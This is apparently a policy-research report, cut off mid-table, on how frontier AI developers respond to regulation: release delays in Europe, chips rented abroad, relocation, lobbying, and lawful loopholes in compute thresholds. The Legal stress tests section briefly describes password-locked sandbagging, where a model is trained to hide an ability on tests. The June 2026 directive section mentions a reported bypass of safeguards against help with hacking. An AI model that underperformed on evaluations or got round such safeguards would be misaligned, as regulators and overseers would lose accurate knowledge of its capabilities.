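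GovAI's count of 68 delays and non-releases seems to add the EU and UK cases together (11% of 375 is about 41, and 7% is about 26), so a model that was late in both places would count twice.

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three have no stated cause. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text models.

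A weakness of this method is that much of the public information about a delay comes from the company responsible, which may prefer to blame a regulator than admit that its product was unfinished. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. It did have a real dispute with regulators, as Ireland's data protection regulator had asked it a month earlier to postpone training on Europeans' public posts. But Meta was also campaigning against the rules at the time, and a researcher can't easily tell from a press statement how much each motive mattered. GovAI's report also hasn't been formally peer reviewed.

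Press coverage made the result sound firmer than it did in the study. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, opens by attributing the whole 11% to data protection rules, although GovAI attributes some cases to other causes. She also quotes John Lidiard, one of the researchers, as saying that regulation led companies to delay or withhold releases, a claim the study makes only "tentatively".

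The EU had more delays than the UK, even though their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. In March 2023, for example, Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then restored access with clearer privacy information and an age check. So a company's expectations about enforcement may matter as much as the wording of the law.

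The law also can't explain why the companies differed so much. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, more than twice the overall rate in each. One possible reason is that Meta holds far more personal data about Europeans than a company like Anthropic does. Another is that Meta has often published its models for anyone to download, which makes them hard to change or withdraw if a regulator objects.

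Most delays did not keep Europeans from the best model available. UK users never waited for the model that ranked first at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but European programmers could use it through Anthropic's API as soon as Americans could.

Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial and built up their compliance departments, and that regulators had clarified the rules. Some of the most capable models went only to selected organisations, and GovAI's researchers think American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

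### The AI Act and the releases since August

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented releases, but its data could hardly have shown much of an effect. The duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

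During those months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Meta refused and said the code went beyond the Act. It still has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties.

Europe has waited longer for some products since the study ended. *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (Marketplace, October 2026) listed three that had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU: Apple's revamped Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant Dots. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank, blamed the EU's strict technology laws, which include competition and data protection rules as well as the AI Act.

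Dots shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a delay. OpenAI launched it in September only for Pro subscribers. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, asked Sam Altman why, and he said it needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help OpenAI learn how people used it. In early December OpenAI made Dots more efficient and extended it to the cheaper Plus subscription. The same rollout brought it to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

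The AI Act does not apply in the UK or Switzerland. If it had been the only obstacle, OpenAI could have launched Dots in London in September. The shared launch date could reflect a shortage of computing power, but OpenAI may also treat Europe as one region and wait until its lawyers have cleared the launch where the rules are strictest.

### Chinese developers and rented chips

Chinese developers have moved model training abroad to get round American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A developer in Beijing couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips for a Chinese data centre without an American licence, but it could rent the same chips in Malaysia because the controls applied to shipping chips and not to using them remotely.

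In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending the data over the internet would have taken months. They trained a model at a rented data centre and took the results home. That November the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models in South-East Asia.

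The developers gave up very little by doing this. They kept their offices, most of their staff and their Chinese customers, and would have had to pay for computing power anyway, so M and R in the earlier inequality were both small. Training is easier to move than the rest of a developer's business because it needs chips and electricity in one place, but the researchers can be somewhere else.

The Chinese companies moved training abroad because they could not get the best chips at home at all. A rule requiring them to publish a safety framework would have been a much smaller burden, so their move does not show that American or European developers would move training to escape a safety rule. Moving training also would not exempt a developer from a rule on sales.

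The American government was slow to respond. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries, including Malaysia, but the Trump administration dropped it that May before companies had to comply. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department finally addressed the renting of restricted chips overseas in an interim rule on 16 November 2026, four years after the first controls. A week later the department put Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, and six other South-East Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers can sell them.

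Megaspeed faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Smuggling chips into China would be evasion, while renting them to Chinese customers from a data centre abroad was generally lawful avoidance until the new rule. Officials can stop smuggling under the old rules but needed the new one to stop renting. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are, which helps against smuggling but doesn't show who is using the chips.

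Nobody has published a reliable count of how much training Chinese developers do abroad, so the amount of leakage the controls caused is unknown. The incentive to rent also depends on American licensing policy, which has changed repeatedly. Lau and colleagues describe records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

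### Manus

The developer of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users, moved away from one government's rule and then faced another's. The company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022 and was small enough to move quickly. It is not a frontier developer, because Manus runs largely on other companies' models.

According to Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026), an AFP report, the American investor Benchmark Capital led a $75 million funding round in May 2025 that valued the company at nearly half a billion dollars. The company then laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan, moved its core staff to Singapore and blocked Chinese users. A source familiar with the company told AFP that the main reason was an American investigation of Benchmark, under rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI companies. The company had first planned to move only a small team that dealt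 with the United States. It did not respond to AFP's questions, so this explanation rests on one unnamed person.

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026 under 2021 rules that let it review foreign investments for national security risks. Manus's staff were in Singapore, but the company behind it, Butterfly Effect, was still registered in China. The authorities had reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems in early June. On 11 August Manus said it would soon be independent again and that it had to delete some user data from the period after the purchase, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus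 to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

Manus really did relocate, cutting jobs in one country and employing staff in another, but it remained within China's reach. It kept a Chinese registration, and its founders could be detained at a Chinese border. A Chinese lawyer quoted by AFP said the decision sent a clear signal that companies could no longer shed their Chinese identity by moving overseas. One blocked sale can't prove that, and China might not have intervened if the buyer had come from a friendlier country. But founders planning a similar move now have reason to expect a damaging response.

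### Lawsuits and lobbying

American developers have mostly stayed where they are and tried to change the rules. Before suing Colorado, xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which xAI said would expose its trade secrets. If a company wins such a case, its competitors may also escape the rule without paying for the lawsuit.

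Companies also have an ally in the Trump administration. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered onerous. The order can't repeal state laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers too burdensome (WTOP News, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026).

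Lawyers call such an override pre-emption. It would remove the state rules while letting a developer keep its customers in every state, which relocation can't do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for it by May. They argue that one national standard would be cheaper to follow than differing state laws. They may also hope that it will be weaker, and the two motives are hard to separate until Congress has a specific text to vote on.

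Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a broad ban on them. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on how companies develop AI for three years but let states regulate how people use it. In exchange, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day breach could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

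That draft would have been stricter than California's law in some respects, so a company could support pre-emption without wanting to escape regulation altogether. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, a later bill she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Companies would gain much less from this version, because California or Illinois could still go beyond the national minimum, and the patchwork would remain wherever states did so.

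Developers have had more success shaping state laws before they pass, which gives them less need to avoid those laws afterwards. New York's bill at first required independent evaluations of models, but the legislature dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement to its bill in July 2025 and then removed it, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which was one of the most disputed parts of the vetoed S.B. 1047.

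Some developers have asked for more regulation. In 2025 Anthropic published a proposed framework for legislators that would apply only to the largest developers. CSIS compares nine schemes, counts this one among the lightest, and calls its lack of security requirements surprising. Anthropic's 2026 request that California let courts block dangerous models went well beyond that framework. Since such a law would also bind less cautious rivals, the request is weak evidence of how the company would treat a rule it had not asked for.

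### Few firms and few months

At the start of December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine model developers for four months, and California's law had been in force for eleven. New York's had not yet taken effect. No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters or its research to escape any of these laws.

Even a fairly high risk of departure could have produced that record. Suppose five developers each had a 10% chance of moving in a given year. The chance that none would move in the first year is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each had a 50% chance of moving, the chance that none would move is 3%. So one year without departures is good evidence against a mass departure, but it doesn't show much about whether one developer might leave within a few years. This calculation assumes that the five developers decide independently, but one departure might encourage others.

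Evidence on releases could accumulate faster than evidence on relocations, because the four companies in GovAI's study release dozens of models a year. The UK would be a useful comparison because it has similar data protection law but no AI Act. If researchers extended the data beyond August 2026 and found that delays had risen in the EU but not in the UK, the AI Act would be a likely cause. The comparison would understate the Act's effect if companies hold products back from both markets until the EU launch is ready, as OpenAI may have done with Dots.

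## Legal stress tests: reclassifying AI systems and companies

A developer could stay in a market but arrange its models or corporate structure so that fewer duties apply. Counts of departures and delayed releases would miss this. The laws are too new for there to be much evidence of it, so some scholars instead read a statute as an adversary would and list lawful moves that would defeat its purpose. The method comes from computer security, where a "red team" attacks its own organisation's systems to find weak points.

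Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply it to the EU AI Act. They list a move only if it complies with the letter of the Act, works against its purpose and saves the firm money. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. But €400,000 hardly matters to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model. A frontier developer would have more reason to avoid a duty that delayed a release or exposed its methods.

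### Scope, exemptions and categories

The taxonomy has three tiers. A firm can try to get outside the Act altogether, fit into one of its exemptions, or move into a category with lighter duties.

| Tier | Possible move under the AI Act | Historical precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An AI system abroad assesses a European applicant, and a person there makes the final decision, so that arguably no AI output is used in the EU | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which EU rules on genetically modified crops did not cover |
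| Exemptions | A company organises commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
| Categories | A company sells a tutoring product as a general-purpose model with many uses, and not as a high-risk education system | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, which faced looser environmental rules |

People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the person in the first example may not make the decision any safer. Some companies want definitions that would make this move easier. Workday, which sells hiring software, has proposed applying AI rules only where AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision.

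The third move may shift duties to someone else without removing them. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's intended purpose can take on the provider's duties, so a school that used a general chatbot to mark exams might inherit them. The school would probably be less able to test the model than the company that built it.

The table oversimplifies the precedents. Plant breeders used radiation for decades before the EU regulated genetically modified crops, and the rules expressly exempted the method, so most breeders weren't reacting to the law. Yew and colleagues also write that Chrysler imported its cars as passenger vehicles and then removed the rear seats to avoid a tax on trucks, but the company that went to court over this practice was Ford, with its Transit Connect van.

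Some of the listed moves may not be lawful either. One is sandbagging, or making a model do worse on tests than it could. Experiments have shown that developers can train a language model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Yew and colleagues compare this to the illegal software Volkswagen used to cut its cars' emissions during tests. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives it misleading information.

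### What a compute threshold counts

Several AI laws impose duties on developers of models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds a threshold. Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, and models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". California and New York both set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

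For many large language models, the number is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. This takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds. The developer doesn't sell this model but uses it for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The large model generates 2 trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens that include the best of this text. The developer later improves the small model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

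| Computation | Operations | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Left out | Probably left out |
| Writing the text, if the developer keeps it private | 4 × 10²⁴ | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the small model | 6 × 10²⁴ | Counted | Counted |
| Later reinforcement learning | 2 × 10²⁴ | Counted | Counted |
| Extra computation when customers use the model | No limit | Left out | Left out |
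| Total for the small model | | 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the line | At most 1.2 × 10²⁵, far below the line |

The small model crosses the EU threshold only because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the compute used to generate private training text, including text the developer discards. If the developer published the text, the total would fall to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but rivals could then train on it too. The guidelines also accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a developer whose true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵ could report 9.5 × 10²⁴ in good faith.

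The Commission may have another way to reach the small model. It treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell one model from another. If the small model is only a later stage of the large one, it could be legally classified as posing systemic risk regardless of its own compute total. The guidelines don't explain how this fits with leaving the large model's training out of that total. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

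In California and New York, the developer is covered because it trained the large model. But the small model is probably not a frontier model, so the developer could release it without publishing a transparency report. A separate company that distilled the large model would probably not be covered at all. New York's legislature first tried to close this gap in 2025 by passing a version that included models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such provision. A court could still treat distillation as one of the "material modifications" that count towards the compute total.

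None of these totals includes computation at the time of use. The developer could let the small model work 50 times longer on each hard question, which might make it much more capable without changing its legal category. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that the AI Act's phrase about compute "used for training" would have to be read quite broadly to cover such reasoning models. However, the compute used to train a model to reason does count.

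Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. If training the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could add 1.5 × 10²⁵ and stay below the limit of 2 × 10²⁵, although a new model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still act if the modification significantly increased the model's capabilities or risk.

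### Revenue and affiliates

The first version of New York's law treated a company as a large developer if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models. The amended law instead requires annual revenue above $500 million, as California's does. A start-up that had raised billions and trained a frontier model but sold very little would have been a large developer under the spending test, but isn't one under the revenue test. It would have to publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework. The law's penalties for missing documents and reports also apply only to large developers.

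Splitting a company in two doesn't reduce the revenue that counts, because both states include the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it. But a minority investor without control is not an affiliate, so a laboratory could get most of its money and computing power from such an investor, even a very large technology company, and still count only its own revenue.

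Other proposals draw this line differently. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, covers the previous 36 months, so a single weak year would matter less. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* counts only revenue derived from AI. A company that sold AI as part of an office software subscription would have to decide how much of the price was for AI, and would have a reason to choose a low figure.

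### Models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only to the sale of AI models doesn't cover a model that is never sold. The European Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal work that is essential to providing a product to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs a bank's credit checks would be covered. It is less clear whether the guidelines cover a model that a developer uses only to help design its next one.

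New York requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, and normally to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a similar duty to report to a California agency. But New York's law applies only to models with some link to the state. An internal model has no customers, so a developer could build and use one elsewhere without losing any in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds no explicit limit of this kind in California's law.

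### Open models and licences

The AI Act exempts developers of some open-source models from keeping technical documentation and appointing a representative in the EU. In June 2025, Yew and colleagues warned of "open-washing", in which a company claims the exemption even though its licence or missing documents keep others from making much use of the model. A month later, the Commission's guidelines dealt with part of the problem by excluding licences that allow only research, charge for commercial use or add restrictions above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

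Even a fully open model gets no exemption if it poses systemic risk, so the most advanced developers gain little from releasing their models openly. New York exempts academic research at accredited universities and a state research consortium, but not open models as such.

A developer can also use its licence to move duties to another company. If it clearly excludes use in the EU, whoever builds the model into a European product becomes the model's provider. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 gave companies based in the EU no rights in the models, but let Europeans use products that others had built on them. The guidelines require the exclusion to cover such products too, so Meta would probably remain the provider.

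### Choosing a national sandbox

The AI Act requires each member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, warns that national regulators may interpret the Act differently and that companies may choose whichever regulator is most favourable. Governments have some reason to compete, since they hope sandboxes will attract AI businesses.

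Ahern also explains why companies may stay away from sandboxes. A sandbox can't relax the rules, a company that completes one gets no presumption that its system complies, and companies may worry about confidentiality. A favourable interpretation of the rules helps a company, but much less than an exemption would. Sandboxes are mainly for high-risk systems such as hiring software. A developer of general-purpose models can't use them to choose its regulator, because only the Commission enforces the duties that apply to those models.

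### How lawmakers and courts can respond

Courts can interpret a rule by its purpose. To "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", the AI Act covers output intended for use in the EU (recital 22). A court could rely on that purpose if a company put a token human decision-maker between its system and the EU.

Courts eventually ruled against practices much like all three historical precedents. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that crops made with newer mutation techniques, such as gene editing, aren't covered by the exemption for older techniques. In 2014 the International Court of Justice found that Japan's Antarctic whaling permits were not for scientific research. Japan designed a new programme with a smaller quota, then left the whaling commission in 2019. Also in 2019, an American appeals court held that vans Ford had been importing since 2009 were cargo vehicles despite their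 temporary seats, and in 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million. A developer may replace an AI model within a year, so a ruling that takes ten years comes too late for that model, though it may deter others.

Lawmakers can also write anti-circumvention clauses. The rules on affiliates and discarded training text are examples that each target one method of avoidance. A general clause could copy the economic-substance test in American tax law and disregard any step whose only substantial purpose is to stay below a threshold. Distillation would usually pass that test, however, because developers would make small models anyway, since they are cheaper to run.

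A third response is to classify models by what they can do. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. This would cover the small model in the example if it were nearly as capable as the large one. But the Commission must first notice and assess the model, and the extra duties start only when it informs the provider. A model that crosses the threshold has those duties immediately, so staying below it can still gain a developer time. Caputo adds that regulators can watch a handful of leading companies, but would struggle if many more could build advanced models.

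Finally, a law can place duties on the company instead of the model. If it covered everything a large developer builds or uses, the developer would gain nothing by splitting its compute between two models. The American state laws do this only in part, since they identify large developers by revenue but apply most duties to their frontier models. A purely company-based rule would still miss a small firm that distilled someone else's model, so it works best alongside designation.

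### From possible moves to actual ones

A list of loopholes shows what firms could do, but not how often they do it. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documentation of avoidance under the AI Act when they wrote, and that courts might reject some of the moves they describe. They also don't estimate what each move would cost a firm, so only a few may be worthwhile.

Finding a capable model below a threshold doesn't prove that its developer was avoiding the rule either. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual formula, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The company had limited access to advanced chips and strong reasons to save computing power regardless of the EU's rules.

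Economists look for avoidance of tax thresholds by checking whether unusually many firms report figures just below them. Researchers could do the same with training compute. If 12 new models fell between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations and only two between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, developers would probably be deliberately staying below the 10²⁵ threshold. However, developers have to notify the Commission only about models that reach the threshold or are likely to, so the Commission would have to ask them for figures on models just below it.

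## What the evidence predicts for frontier AI developers

How well a rule binds a frontier developer depends on which part of the company it applies to, because some parts are much easier to move than others.

| Part of the developer | How easily it moves | Who could block the move | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Easily between American states; abroad, often at a cost in tax | Shareholders, tax authorities and, for OpenAI, the attorneys general who oversee its non-profit parent | Tesla's move to Texas; tax inversions |
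| Staff | Easily one at a time; rarely as a whole research team | The staff themselves; governments, through visas or exit bans | Manus |
| Chips and data centres | Hardly at all once installed; new ones can go wherever there is power and an export licence | The US Commerce Department; the cloud companies that own them | Factories that stayed while profits moved to tax havens |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Quickly, as files | The US Commerce Department | Patents and trademarks |
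| Capital | Quickly, until the company commits it | The US Treasury, banks and investors | Foreign banks under FATCA |
| Customers | Not at all; the developer can only give them up | The customers' own government | Container ships that need Rotterdam |

The comparison between weights and patents is limited because weights are only useful where there are chips to run them. A company can transfer a patent to Bermuda and go on using the invention in California, but a developer that copied its weights to Vienna would still need a data centre there or have to rent one elsewhere.

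Most of the chips used for frontier AI are under American control. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) puts the American share of the world's frontier AI compute at roughly three-quarters, but gives no source. That share may include data centres that American companies own abroad.

Revenue is somewhat more spread out. The United States supplied nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The remaining $1.6 billion or so came from all other countries, and the EU supplied only part of that. Revenue has since grown rapidly, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so these shares may have changed.

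As of 30 September 2026, Anthropic had also promised to spend about $895 billion with its suppliers, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash at $131 billion. To meet those commitments, Anthropic needs many more years of sales and probably more outside money, so it would struggle if it lost its banks or investors.

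### Could an American developer leave?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety research group, considers a company that wants to get out of the American government's reach. It would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it, because the government could still put pressure on it through anything it left behind. The essay argues that the president could stop such a move, and probably would:

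1. **Export controls.** Advanced chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can tighten without asking Congress. Shipping a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell it.
2. **Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. A company could hardly move without such transactions, and breaking the order could mean prison.
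3. **Chip supply.** A company that abandoned its American chips would have to buy new ones. The government could threaten to cut off any chipmaker that supplied it from American equipment and software, much as TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. Global banks that do business in the United States would have to refuse it too.
4. **Political will.** Both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. Redwood Research expects that a departure would dominate the news for weeks and that the president would have to act. The United States has put pressure on allies before, for example over Iran sanctions, so moving to a friendly country might not help.

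A frontier developer couldn't leave secretly either, because it would need to move millions of chips. Smugglers often move them in batches of a few thousand.

If this argument is right, a federal official can ignore a developer's threat to leave the country. The argument doesn't apply to moves between states, so a state official still has to take seriously a threat to move from, say, California to Texas.

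Some readers doubted the fourth step, arguing that the government may care less about keeping AI at home than its speeches suggest, since it has allowed chip sales to China and American-backed data centres in the Middle East. Redwood Research answers that chip exports earn money for American companies and that the government can stop them later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. This distinction is valid, but both sides are guessing how a president would react.

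The argument also weakens over time, because developers replace their chips every few years and could install the next ones elsewhere. A company could put most of its new data centres abroad without announcing a departure. A Biden administration rule would have required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, but it is no longer in force. Washington could still refuse export licences for the chips. Anthropic warned investors that future export controls could limit where it builds data centres, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*.

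Researchers can also leave one at a time. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind started Mistral, a French developer, and the American government didn't object. Redwood Research accepts that individuals can leave, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with their former company.

The legal powers also have limits. The emergency powers act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 American judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too. Courts have also ruled against President Trump's use of the act to impose tariffs, though Redwood Research thinks that ruling matters little here because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is a prohibition.

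The argument is strong against a complete and sudden departure that the president opposes, but much weaker against a slow shift of new data centres to countries the president likes.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company would disable both models for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

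The letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to bypass the safeguards that limit the model's help with hacking. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws that were already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

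Politics may have played a part. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Department of War over military uses of its models, and the department said it had since moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other systems (Fortune, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

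This shows that the government can stop a developer from serving foreigners within hours and without a new law. It also shows how a restriction can spread when a company can't divide its product. Anthropic did not try to sort its customers by nationality, so Americans lost access to the models too. The episode doesn't test Redwood Research's whole argument, because Anthropic was not trying to leave.

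A government's power to keep a company in the country can also give the company a reason to want to leave. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic has since warned investors that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. A developer that sells worldwide might well prefer a stricter government if it gave more notice of restrictions.

Austria tried to take advantage of this. In late June its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU explore bringing Anthropic to Europe. He offered "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suits this company", according to The Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions*. He didn't explain how the move would work. Pröll was offering predictable rules, whereas governments that compete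 for mobile firms usually offer looser rules or lower taxes.

Toma objects that a company can move its offices and headquarters to Europe and still depend on American chips and cloud providers, which Washington could cut off. Anthropic also seems to be planning to stay in the United States. Four months after Pröll's letter, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described it as a Delaware company with its main offices in San Francisco that was applying to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in New York.

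### Leakage through rivals

Even if every American developer stays, a rule that slows them down can shift activity abroad, because customers may turn to foreign developers that don't have to follow it. According to Zhou, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions develop and sell products faster. A prospectus is weak evidence of how likely this is, because companies list even unlikely risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

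The fear does seem to affect what developers do. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone and would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to automate its own research. Most of those rivals are American, so a federal rule that bound all the American developers would remove much of the problem, though they would still face Chinese competition.

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules wouldn't solve this, for three reasons. First, a lead in AI never lasts long. Second, good rules slow development only a little. Abiri says that companies report smoother development under clear rules, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Third, deregulation makes every country less safe, because it spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a country's lead over its rivals doesn't protect it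 from those.

The environmental evidence supports Abiri's argument about rules that are cheap to comply with. It is much less informative about a limit on training, which would restrict developers' main activity. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. This is hard to reconcile with Toma's figure that private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that in the EU, though the two economies differ in many other ways.

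How quickly foreign developers could take over depends on how far behind they are. Abiri's figures for the gap between American and Chinese models date from early 2025, several generations of models ago, so they can't settle how far Chinese or open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) trail now. A percentage on a benchmark also doesn't translate directly into months, and the lag in months is what matters here. If rivals trail by L months and keep their pace, while a rule slows American developers by a share s, the lead disappears after

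L / s

months. Suppose the lag is eight months. A rule that slowed American developers by 5% would take 160 months to erase the lead. One that halved their pace would take 16 months, and a complete stop would take eight. So leakage through rivals is a weak objection to a disclosure duty and a serious one to a strict limit on training.

However, rivals may not keep up their current pace. Anthropic says that others have tried to distil its models by sending them large numbers of queries. A rival that learns partly from American models would slow down when American developers did, and would have nobody to copy once it caught up. American chip controls also hold back Chinese developers. Open-weight models make leakage harder to reverse, because regulators can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

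### Three cases

No rule in an older industry closely resembles a rule on training AI, so the probabilities below are judgements rather than calculations. They cover the first two years after each rule takes effect, unless the table gives another period. "Leading developers" means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

| Rule | Likeliest response | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
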